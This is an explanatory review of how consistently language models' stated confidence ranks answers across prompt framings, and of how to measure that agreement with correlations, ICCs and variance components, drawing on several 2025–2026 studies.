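# How stable a language model's stated confidence is across prompts, and how far it can be explained

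## What is a confidence report, and when do two prompts ask for the same one?

A confidence report is a language model's statement of how likely its answer is to be correct. People use confidence reports to decide which answers to check, and automated systems can use them to decide when to pass a question to a human. Asking models for their confidence became popular after *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated usually matched their accuracy better than their probabilities of generating those answers did. Asking also works on closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

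Researchers have since tried to explain these reports by looking inside models, but an explanation needs something stable to explain. If a model ranks its answers differently when a user asks for a percentage than when the user asks for a verbal label, "the model's confidence" may not refer to a single quantity.

### One answer, four requests

Suppose a user asks in which year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers "1869". The user wants to know how sure the model is of "1869" and tries four requests:

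- Give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is correct.
- Choose one of five labels: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing, no idea.
- Answer or pass, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 2 and a pass scores 0.
- Give the number from 0 to 100 again, after the user has written "I think that's wrong".

The number, the labels and the points come from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), which used them on five small Qwen2.5 models. The doubting user comes from *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), an experiment on how different follow-up messages affect a model's answers and confidence.

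Each request is a framing, a way of asking for the report. Going from the number to the labels changes the scale. Going from the number to answer-or-pass changes the task, because the model now makes a choice with consequences instead of describing a probability. The user's doubt changes the context. An example that would change only the wording is "From 0 to 100, how likely is it that 1869 is right?"

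### Which changes should leave the ranking alone

A hypothetical rational reporter has one probability of being correct for each of its answers and reports it honestly. Over a few hundred questions, those probabilities rank its answers from most to least certain. The kind of change in framing determines how much of that ranking should stay the same.

A change of wording alone should leave the confidence scores unchanged. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this on 99 trivia questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in two equivalent ways, once with a paraphrase and once by requesting the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from one. Scores on a 0-to-1 scale changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers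 crossed a threshold of 0.8. The study is small, and Sonnet ran with its provider's default randomness, so some of the change in its scores might also appear if the same prompt were repeated.

A change of scale should preserve the order of the answers but can create ties. Five labels allow at most five ranks, so answers that would get 91 and 97 may both come out as "certain". This loses detail but shouldn't be counted as disagreement. Researchers can introduce distortion, though, when they convert labels back into numbers. In one version of their conversion, Ghosh and colleagues set each label's value to the accuracy of the answers that received it. They replaced this with a fixed conversion because it was circular. It could also change the order, because "fairly confident" would outrank "certain" whenever the model was right more often with the weaker label.

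Suppose the task is instead to answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, two points lost for a wrong one, and zero for passing. If the reporter's probability of being correct is *c*, answering earns *c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 3*c* − 2 points on average, so it should answer when *c* is at least 2/3. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for a general penalty λ, which is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 100 raises it to about 0.99. The choice divides the ranking at the threshold, so no answer the reporter passes on should have a higher probability of being correct than one it gives.

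Actual models apply the threshold badly. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly passed more often, even when explicitly told to use their confidence in deciding. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, ten models made the decision implied by their own stated confidence in 12% to 62% of cases. This is strong evidence that the models do not weigh the stakes, but weaker evidence that their decisions rank answers differently from their stated confidence. A model that answers everything has set the threshold in the wrong place but has not reversed the order of any two answers. To do that, it would have to pass on an answer it rated highly and give one it rated lower, under the same penalty.

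Context is the hard case because it can contain evidence. A user who writes "I think that's wrong" may know something. Let *L* be the probability that the user objects to a correct answer, divided by the probability that the user objects to a wrong one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the reporter's odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), by *L*. With *L* = 1/2, a confidence of 0.90 should fall to 0.82 and one of 0.60 to 0.43. If the user objects to every answer and each objection is equally informative, the ranking of answers by confidence should stay the same. If the user objects only to some answers, or proposes a rival such as "1859", the evidence differs from question to question and even a perfect reporter may reorder its answers.

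### Why the answer must stay the same

All of this assumes that the reports concern the same answer. Suppose the percentage prompt repeats the question, and the model now answers "1859", the year digging began, and gives it 60%. Under the label prompt, it answers "1869" and chooses "certain". The two reports differ, but they are consistent because they concern different answers.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call this requirement the alignment rule. Every confidence score, and the judgement of whether the answer is correct, must refer to the same model answer to the same question. The rule is easy to break by accident. Kim and Kang gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions under two prompts, one asking for a guess with a probability and the other for just the guess. The two answers differed on 59.5% of the questions.

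That figure counts any difference in spelling, so many of the pairs presumably mean the same thing. But spelling also affects confidence. When Kim and Kang gave the models two accepted forms of the same correct answer, confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alternative. A comparison that holds the answer fixed therefore needs to use exactly the same string.

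There are two practical ways to keep the answer fixed. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, saves the model's answer, collects a number and a label for it in a separate step, and later shows the model the same answer and lets it either give that answer to a user or abstain. Kim and Kang write the answer into the model's reply themselves and have the model fill in only the probability. When the answer was the model's own, writing it in changed average confidence by at most 0.022 for any combination of model and dataset, so the procedure has very little effect on the report.

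The rule is harder to follow when the context changes, because a conversation normally invites a new answer. In Tran's dialogues, the model answered again after each user message and often adopted an answer the user had supplied. Tran's measures included P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when judging whether its answer is true or false. When the user argued for a wrong answer, P(True) fell by about 0.26 on average, but by 0.85 on the questions where the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The drop on those questions cannot count as lost confidence in an answer, because the answer changed.

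Even when the answer string is fixed, the reported confidence may depend on it less than one would expect. Kim and Kang asked models for their confidence in the correct answer and in another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer scored only 0.056 higher on average. The two scores were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. The models did react to absurd answers taken from other questions, giving them an average score of 0.183. Much of the confidence they report in a plausible answer seems to come from the question.

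### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Psychologists study both properties in people, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models monitor themselves, uses their term "sensitivity"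 for discrimination.

Confidence reports can be perfectly calibrated without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE, though its reports are useless for choosing which answers to trust. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, converted to calibrated probabilities, had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. But agreement did twice as well on resolution, which measures how well a score sorts right answers from wrong ones.

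Kumaran points out that AUROC stays the same under any conversion that preserves order, so we can use it to compare a framing that asks for a percentage with one that asks for a ten-step label. ECE depends on the numbers themselves. Neither measure shows whether two framings agree. Two framings could each put 75% of correct-and-wrong pairs in the right order but succeed on different pairs, so agreement has to be measured separately, with a correlation between their reports.

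### Signals that are not reports

The literature also uses "confidence" for three quantities that the model never states.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang average it over the answer's tokens so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Their main experiment shows how much this score depends on the text placed before the answer. Across five models and four datasets, they changed that text while keeping the answers, the stated confidence and the correctness labels fixed. When the answers followed a bare question, their token probability averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568. When they followed the prompt that had produced them, it averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.702, therefore ranked answers better than token probability did with the bare question, but worse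 with the original prompt.

Most of this shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, eliminated the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence. The shift also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for most models on multiple-choice questions, where the plainer prompt already told the model to reply with a single letter. Token probability therefore has no neutral setting that could provide a true value for checking a report.

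Agreement among repeated samples is the share of fresh answers that match the original. It measures how consistent the model is, but a model can be consistently wrong. In Meyer and colleagues' study, all three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors. Stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones far better than agreement did in that study (AUROC 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek). Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement did better than stated confidence. They used ten samples instead of three, much smaller models and much harder questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they don't justify substituting one measure for the other.

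The last signal comes from inside the model. Activations are the numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from these activations. Two "confidence probes" can predict different quantities. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict, before the model had written anything, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. Tran trained probes to predict whether the first answer was correct and then kept them unchanged for the rest of the conversation.

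P(True) is a confidence report in some work but not all. Tran reads it as a probability from the model's output distribution. Meyer and colleagues have the model write it as a number in a second reply, which makes it a confidence report under another framing.

Tran tracked these signals through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence fell as the user kept writing, even when accuracy was flat or rising. Token probability often rose on the same turns. P(True) barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. The probe's reading rose both on answers that stayed wrong and on answers the model had corrected. That pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other five models.

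### What an explanation has to survive

If a researcher trains a probe that predicts the 0-to-100 number well, the probe may have found the model's estimate of how likely "1869" is to be right, or just whatever makes the model write "95" in reply to that particular prompt. Data from the percentage prompt alone can't separate the two. The researcher has to keep the answers fixed, change the wording or the scale, and see whether the probe still predicts the order of the reports. The prompt with the doubting user is a worse first test, because a change in order there could be a reasonable response to evidence.

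## How is agreement between framings measured?

Suppose a researcher fixes five answers and asks a model for its confidence in each, from 0 to 100, under four framings. The reports below are invented.

| Answer | Framing A | Framing B | Framing C | Framing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 95 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 97 | 80 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 99 | 70 |
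| Pearson correlation with A | | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation with A | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ICC(2,1) with A | | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0 |

Every report is 20 points lower under B than under A. Under C, the reports are all in the nineties but keep the same order. D has the same five numbers as A, but most of them are attached to different answers.

### Correlation and absolute agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired reports follow a straight line. The calculation subtracts each framing's average and divides by its spread, so a uniform shift has no effect, and A and B correlate at 1. The steps in C are uneven, which lowers its correlation with A to 0.93. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so uneven steps don't affect it either, and A and C correlate at 1.

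The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can count a shift in average confidence between framings as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the ICC as the variance of interest, here the variance between answers, divided by the total variance. ICC(2,1), the version for absolute agreement between single reports, also includes the variance between the framings' averages in the total.

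Averaged over framings A and B, the five answers score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, which have a variance of 250. The framings' averages are 80 and 60, which have a variance of 200. The residual variance is zero because every answer's score drops by the same amount between framings. ICC(2,1) is therefore 250/(250 + 200), or about 0.56.

A second version, ICC(3,1), measures consistency and leaves out the 200, so it equals 1 for A and B. It is still stricter than Pearson correlation, because it falls when the gaps between answers are larger under one framing than under the other. It is only 0.40 for A and C.

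The choice of coefficient depends on the use. Someone who checks every answer rated below 80 needs absolute agreement, since switching from A to B raises the number of answers to check from two to four. A researcher who wants to know what inside a model determines the order of its answers can ignore the shift. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both ICCs when they differ, because the gap between them is a sign of a systematic shift.

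Simpler measures can mislead about how well rankings agree. Meyer and colleagues reported two easily understood figures, the average change in scores and the number of scores that crossed a threshold. In the table, the average change from A is 20 points for B and only 16 for D. By that measure D agrees better with A, even though its ranking of the answers is unrelated to A's.

Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two framings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A and D order five of the ten pairs the same way and five differently, so tau is 0, which indicates no overall agreement. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used tau to compare language models' ratings of school lessons with those of human experts because it doesn't depend on how each rater uses the scale.

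### Where the variance comes from

A coefficient summarises agreement without showing what reduced it. For that, a researcher can write each report as a sum:

report = overall average + answer effect + framing effect + answer-by-framing interaction + noise

The answer effect is the part of an answer's confidence that all framings share, so its variance is the shared component. The framing effect is a shift that applies to every answer, like the 20 points in B. The interaction is whatever a framing does to some answers and not to others. An example would be if a label prompt made a model more confident about dates and less confident about names. Noise is the variation between repeated calls with the same prompt.

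This is the approach of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. The theory calls each kind of choice a facet. Framing is one facet, and a study can include others. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has two facets, tasks and raters, and splits the variance in essay scores into seven parts: one each for persons, tasks and raters, one for each two-way interaction, and one that combines the three-way interaction with the remaining variance. A confidence study that varied wording and scale separately would have the same seven parts, with answers, wordings and scales in place of persons, tasks and raters.

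Take invented variances of 100 for the answers, 50 for the framings, 60 for the interaction and 40 for noise. If the reports spread equally widely under every framing, the expected correlation between two framings is

answer variance / (answer variance + interaction variance + noise variance) = 100/200 = 0.50.

The framing variance does not affect the correlation, which would still be 0.50 if that variance were 5,000. It does lower absolute agreement, which is 100/250, or 0.40. Only the interaction and the noise lower the correlation. Averaging many calls under each framing removes the noise but not the interaction, so two framings would still correlate at only 100/160, or 0.63. Averaging over framings reduces both. Two averages, each over four different framings with one call per framing, would correlate at 100/(100 + 100/4), or 0.80.

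In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reports a measurement in which the interaction between model and prompt was the main problem. The scores came from model activations and were supposed to show how well a model senses that it is being evaluated. Noël compared four Qwen2.5 models with 36 pairs of contrasting prompts around identical task text. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The model-prompt interaction was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items. The coefficient for ranking the models from one prompt pair and one sample of items was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

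Those scores rank models rather than answers and don't measure confidence, so the percentages don't apply to confidence reports, but the same arithmetic does. If framings reorder the answers, asking about more answers estimates the low correlation between framings more precisely but doesn't raise it.

### Why the same prompt has to come first

A cross-framing correlation of 0.50 can occur without any framing-specific ranking. If interaction were 0 and noise were 100, instead of 60 and 40, the correlation would still be 0.50. The model would then give unsteady numbers under any prompt, and changing the prompt would not make them less steady.

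Repeating one framing separates the two cases. Everything specific to the framing stays the same from call to call, so the expected correlation between repeats is

(answer variance + interaction variance) / (answer variance + interaction variance + noise variance).

The correlation between repeats is 160/200, or 0.80, in the first case and 100/200, or 0.50, in the second. A researcher can also correct for noise by dividing the cross-framing correlation by the correlation between repeats. This gives 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, in the first case and 0.50/0.50, or 1, in the second. These are the correlations that unlimited calls would give. If the two framings have different repeat correlations, the divisor is the square root of their product.

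With only one call for each answer and framing, no calculation can separate interaction from noise. For this reason, Liljequist and colleagues merge the two into a single term, and Hardy and Kim do the same with noise and the highest-order interaction in their design. Two confidence studies, by Meyer and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, do not report repeating the same confidence prompt on the same answers, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from framing and how much from noise.

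Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, the consistency of scores when the same test is given again, from parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores between different versions of a test that should be equivalent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies the first to independent runs of the same prompt with the same settings and the second to prompts that mean the same but differ in wording. A cross-framing correlation measures parallel-forms reliability only if the framings are equivalent, and a prompt in which a user doubts the answer is not equivalent to one without the doubt.

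Repeated runs are still needed when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to 0. Lin points out that outputs can still vary because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates. The suggested number of runs is 5 to 100, depending on how much the responses vary. Repeated runs can also show perfect agreement without the model answering again, because some research software saves replies and returns the saved copy when it receives an identical prompt.

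The access route can greatly affect how consistently a model repeats its ratings. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated metaphors in two separate sessions. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 through the programming interface but at 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. If two confidence framings each correlated with their own repeats at only 0.66, then 0.66 would be the highest correlation to expect between them.

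*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) first checks whether a model repeats its preference under the original prompt, then whether it keeps that preference when the options are reordered and when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Passing the first check doesn't show that the model will pass the second. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of a personality questionnaire, but warns that these measure only how consistently the same models generate their responses.

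### Saturation and ties

If a model reports 95 for every answer under two framings, the reports agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined because they don't vary. If the reports vary only a little, even small amounts of noise can account for most of the variation. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points in each framing lowers an otherwise perfect correlation to 0.92 when the underlying reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, and to 0.31 when their standard deviation is 2 points.

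*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) shows how far simple agreement and the ICC can diverge. A language model scored 57 medical interactions twice with the same configuration. Its two scores for risk level matched exactly in 88% of cases, but their ICC was only 0.16. Its scores for agreement with policy matched exactly in 84% of cases, and their ICC was 0.83. A high match rate can occur with a low ICC when nearly every case gets the same risk level, because matches are then likely and there is little variance between cases.

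Ties also put an upper limit on rank correlation. Imagine a perfect reporter that ranks hundreds of answers without ties under one framing. A second framing keeps that order but gives some answers the same value. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers at each tied value, the highest possible Spearman correlation between the two framings is approximately

√(1 − *p*₁³ − *p*₂³ − …).

Five labels that each cover a fifth of the answers lower the limit only to 0.98, but uneven use can lower it much more. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical reports were 90 or higher. If all of those had been the same number and every other report had been distinct, the limit would have been 0.58. The actual limit may have been higher, because the reports within that range could have differed. But the example shows that saturation alone can push a perfect reporter below 0.60,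 the minimum that Ghosh and colleagues had set for every pair of formats.

These limits assume that the second framing has no ties. Two framings that tie exactly the same answers can still correlate at 1, so the limit for a given study depends on both framings' distributions.

### Yes-or-no formats

An answer-or-pass prompt produces the most ties because it allows only two values. Suppose a perfect reporter's confidence is normally distributed, and it answers exactly when its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. The Pearson correlation between its confidence and its choices is still only 0.80 if it answers half the questions, and 0.58 if it answers 90% of them.

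The general formula is φ(*z*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers on one side of the threshold, *z* is the threshold's position in standard deviations from the mean, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve there. For an even split, the formula gives 0.399/0.5. The corresponding limits for Spearman correlation are 0.87 and 0.52, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Correlation can understate agreement even more when both formats are yes-or-no. Suppose a perfect reporter gives 50% of its answers when mistakes carry a large penalty and 90% when they carry a small one. It never contradicts itself, because the 90% includes every answer in the 50%, yet its two sets of choices correlate at only 0.33.

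A minimum correlation of 0.60 is therefore much harder to reach when comparing a number with an answer-or-pass choice than when comparing two numbers. Ghosh and colleagues applied the same minimum to both. Their correlations were well below 0.52, so a 90/10 split alone would not explain them, but a fair threshold would have accounted for the split.

AUROC avoids this problem if it measures how well the numerical reports separate questions the model answered from those it passed on, rather than correct answers from wrong ones. A perfect reporter scores 1 at any threshold, as long as no answered question has the same reported number as a passed one.

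### Pooling easy and hard questions

Saturation and yes-or-no formats make agreement look too low, while combining datasets can make it look too high. Suppose two framings each give an average report of 80 on an easy dataset and 40 on a hard one of the same size. Within each dataset, each framing's reports have a standard deviation of 10, and the two framings are uncorrelated. Across the combined datasets, their correlation is 0.80, because the difference between the dataset averages produces a covariance of 400 and each framing's total variance is 500.

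The 0.80 is correct, but it shows only that both framings separate the easy dataset from the hard one. It doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust within either dataset.

Ghosh and colleagues' data contain a real example, although it compares stated confidence with an internal probe rather than one framing with another. Over all their test questions, the raw signals had a rank correlation of 0.086. When they calibrated each signal separately for each model-dataset pair, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the pairs. This makes sense, because calibration moves both signals towards the accuracy for that pair, which varies a lot.

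Pooling models can have the opposite effect. If one framing raises one model's reported confidence by 20 points and lowers another's by 20, the combined correlation drops even when each model's ranking is perfectly stable. Calculating the correlation separately for each model and dataset before averaging avoids both problems. Ghosh and colleagues give a single correlation for each pair of confidence formats and do not state how they combined their 30 combinations, so pooling could have raised or lowered those figures.

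### Why 0.60 is a convention

Treating 0.60 as the point at which reports start to measure the same thing is a convention, and medical researchers use several standards for the ICC. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning of surgically treated calcaneal fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors rate scans of repaired heel bones, uses one in which 0.60 to 0.74 is "good", and sets 0.60 as its minimum. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses another, in which 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate". *Measuring what matters in healthcare* cites a third that requires 0.70. For psychological tests, Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks.

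A threshold for one coefficient can't be applied to another either. Framings A and B pass any threshold for Spearman correlation, but their ICC(2,1) of 0.56 is below the minimum of 0.60.

If the reports under two framings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.60, the framings put a random pair of answers in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.90, they do so about 86% of the time. Agreement of 70% may be tolerable for picking the least certain tenth of a large set of answers to check, but it is weak evidence that two prompts measure the same quantity. It also limits how much of the reports any explanation can account for. Ghosh and colleagues set their threshold of 0.60 before they saw the data, so they could not adjust it to fit the result. This is a good reason to believe that the test was fair, but it doesn't justify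 choosing 0.60 over 0.50 or 0.70.

### What a study should report

The exact prompts, model versions, dates and sampling settings come first, along with how the researchers kept the answers fixed. Beyond these, a reader needs enough information to tell a framing effect from the other causes of a low or high coefficient:

- **Repeats of each framing.** *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is a good model. It runs each questionnaire five times, averages the correlation over all ten pairs of runs and adds an ICC. Confidence studies could do this for every framing and set the result beside the cross-framing correlation.
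- **A rank correlation and a measure of absolute agreement.** *Look It Up* (2025) compares two wordings of a confidence request by Pearson correlation, which on its own can't show whether one wording makes the model more confident across the board. The report should name the exact form of any ICC.
- **Whether the coefficient describes single reports or averages.** In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), several of the measures that models inferred about users had ICCs of 0.93 to 0.99 for a single run, and averages of four runs had ICCs above 0.999. A user who asks once gets the single-run figure.
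- **The distribution of reports under each framing.** This includes the share at the most common value, the number of distinct values and, for answer-or-pass, the share of passes. From these a reader can calculate the highest attainable correlation.
- **Unusable replies.** *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates whether a model produces a readable confidence at all from whether that confidence is calibrated. Readable replies may still contain almost no information. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, at least 99% of the replies from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, were readable in every format. But it used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", so they excluded its label-based confidence.
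- **Results for each model and dataset, with intervals.** A correlation of 0.60 from 100 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.71, which spans several of the medical categories. With 1,000 answers it narrows to about 0.56 to 0.64. Variance components can be far less certain when there are few objects to compare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated from five models how well their safety rankings would hold up under other test conditions, and obtained a coefficient of 0.251 with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

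## How well do reports from different framings agree?

In the studies below, correlations between framings range from −0.07 to 0.88. They are high when a study reworded a request for a number on large commercial models, and low when it replaced the number with a label or a decision on small open models. The studies appear in order of how much they changed, from wording to scale to task.

### Changing the wording

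*Look It Up* is mainly about how commercial models use web search, but it includes a small check on how they state confidence. In August 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 questions about dated facts, such as "Who was the president of Mozambique in 1996?" One prompt instructed them to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

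The reports under the two prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 for Sonnet and 0.85 for GPT-5. With web search, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.84. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.77 to 0.89 for the lowest correlation and 0.83 to 0.92 for the highest, so the differences among the four correlations are too small to interpret. If the reports were normally distributed, the two prompts would put 82% to 84% of answer pairs in the same order.

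The models gave their answer and confidence in one reply, so they answered the question again under each prompt. Some pairs of reports may therefore concern different answers, and agreement about a fixed answer may be even higher.

Some of the study's other figures for these two models are inconsistent. It reports that GPT-5 was 75.5% accurate without search on the full set of 783 questions, but a separate breakdown lists 418 wrong answers without search, which would make its accuracy at most 46.6%. Likewise, Sonnet's accuracy is 73.1% in one place and at most 52.5% in the other. The correlations don't depend on which answers count as correct, so they may still be right, but they need to be replicated.

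Even at face value, the result covers a very small change. Both prompts use the word "confidence" and the same scale.

### Changing the scale

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, changed more and kept the answer fixed. Their study covers 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. A model first answered a question. They then asked for its confidence in that answer in seven ways:

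- as a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10
- as a "confidence" or a "certainty" instead of a "probability"
- as one of 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which the prompt gave either as a plain list or as lettered options.

They converted all the replies to a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average robustness of 0.913 across four sets of trivia and science questions. The averages for the individual sets ranged from 0.895 to 0.928.

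That figure looks like a correlation but isn't one. It is

robustness = 1 − average over questions of the standard deviation of the reports on that question.

A score of 0.913 therefore means that the reports on a typical question had a standard deviation of 0.087, or about 9 points out of 100. Part of this spread comes from converting verbal reports to numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that gives that answer under one framing and 100% under another appears inconsistent by 5 points.

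The measure also runs from about 0.5 to 1, rather than from 0 to 1, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A model that gives the same number for everything scores 1. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a reporter that chose 0 or 1 at random, with odds that depended on the question's difficulty, still scored 0.72 on a companion measure with the same formula.

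A value of 0.913 is compatible with nearly any correlation between two requests, so it is weak evidence that they rank the questions similarly. The measure ignores how much confidence varies from question to question. Suppose that every question has a standard deviation of 0.087 across the seven requests, and that no request shifts the reports as a whole. If the underlying confidence has a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions, two requests will correlate at about 0.91. With a standard deviation of 0.10 they will correlate at 0.53, and with 0.05, at 0.22. If the whole 0.087 instead came from requests that shift every report equally, the correlation would be 1.

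High robustness seems to partly reflect scores that hardly change. Xia and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much more a confidence score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. Robustness and sensitivity were negatively correlated across the confidence methods and models in the study (Kendall's tau of −0.47). Stated confidence had very low sensitivity, averaging 0.03 to 0.08 depending on the dataset.

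The study does show that the confidence request matters more than the rest of the prompt. When Xia and colleagues instead tried ten versions of the instruction for answering the question and kept the confidence request the same, robustness was 0.986 and the typical standard deviation was 0.014, about a sixth of the 0.087 above. But averages like these can hide extreme cases. When asked which element, named after figures in Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 after five and 0 after the other five.

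For some of the models, Xia and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations between the seven requests. They report that numerical requests correlated better with each other than with the verbal phrases, and that larger models were steadier than smaller ones. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially with the lettered phrases.

Ghosh and colleagues found far less agreement when they replaced numbers with labels. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, none larger than the smallest open models in the previous study. Each model received 500 questions from each of six sets, which were two from PopQA (popular and obscure subjects), two from MATH (easier and harder competition problems), and one each from SimpleQA (hard short-answer questions) and GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic). This gives 30 combinations of model and question set, and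 15,000 numerical reports.

The Spearman correlation between the number and the five-step label was 0.126, against a target of 0.60. Under the same normal approximation as before, the two formats put about 54% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Converting the labels into numbers can't explain the low correlation, because it keeps the labels in order.

The 7B base model, with its two labels, might have affected the result. It supplies a fifth of the numerical reports, and Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether its labels count towards the 0.126.

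A third study, *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' self-ratings stayed the same when a verbal scale replaced the numerical one. Twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved tasks and then rated themselves from 1 to 10. They rated their effort, understanding, ability, enjoyment, self-esteem and progress towards their goals, and then their confidence that they had solved the task.

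This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The check was mainly meant to show that the six new ratings weren't noise, rather than to study confidence. It also used a few representative tasks that varied widely in difficulty. On average, the models got 89% of the causal reasoning questions right, but only 4% of those on the pronunciation of Japanese characters. A coefficient calculated across such tasks will be high even if both scales only separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

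The same study shows what happens when a prompt asks about a neighbouring quantity. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, although picking the best of seven ratings after the fact flatters that figure. A cleaner test adds effort to a statistical model that already uses confidence to predict success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the gain with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

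pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the predictors / log-likelihood without them),

and found that effort raised it by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. If effort were just confidence under another name, it would have added almost nothing. A researcher who swaps "How confident are you?" for "How hard was that?" has therefore changed what the prompt measures as well as how it is worded.

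### Changing the task

The answer-or-pass format gives the lowest correlation. Ghosh and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.069 between a model's numeric confidence and its decision to answer, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to −0.030. Labels correlated more strongly with the decision, at 0.247, but still far below 0.60.

The models' stated confidence and their decisions contradict each other. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, so answering has a positive expected score when the probability of being correct is above 2/3. A model that reports 90 or higher should therefore answer. The models reported 90 or higher 13,121 times out of 15,000, but passed on 26.8% of those questions, or about 3,500. If the reports were accurate, passing gave up an expected 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 points or more per question.

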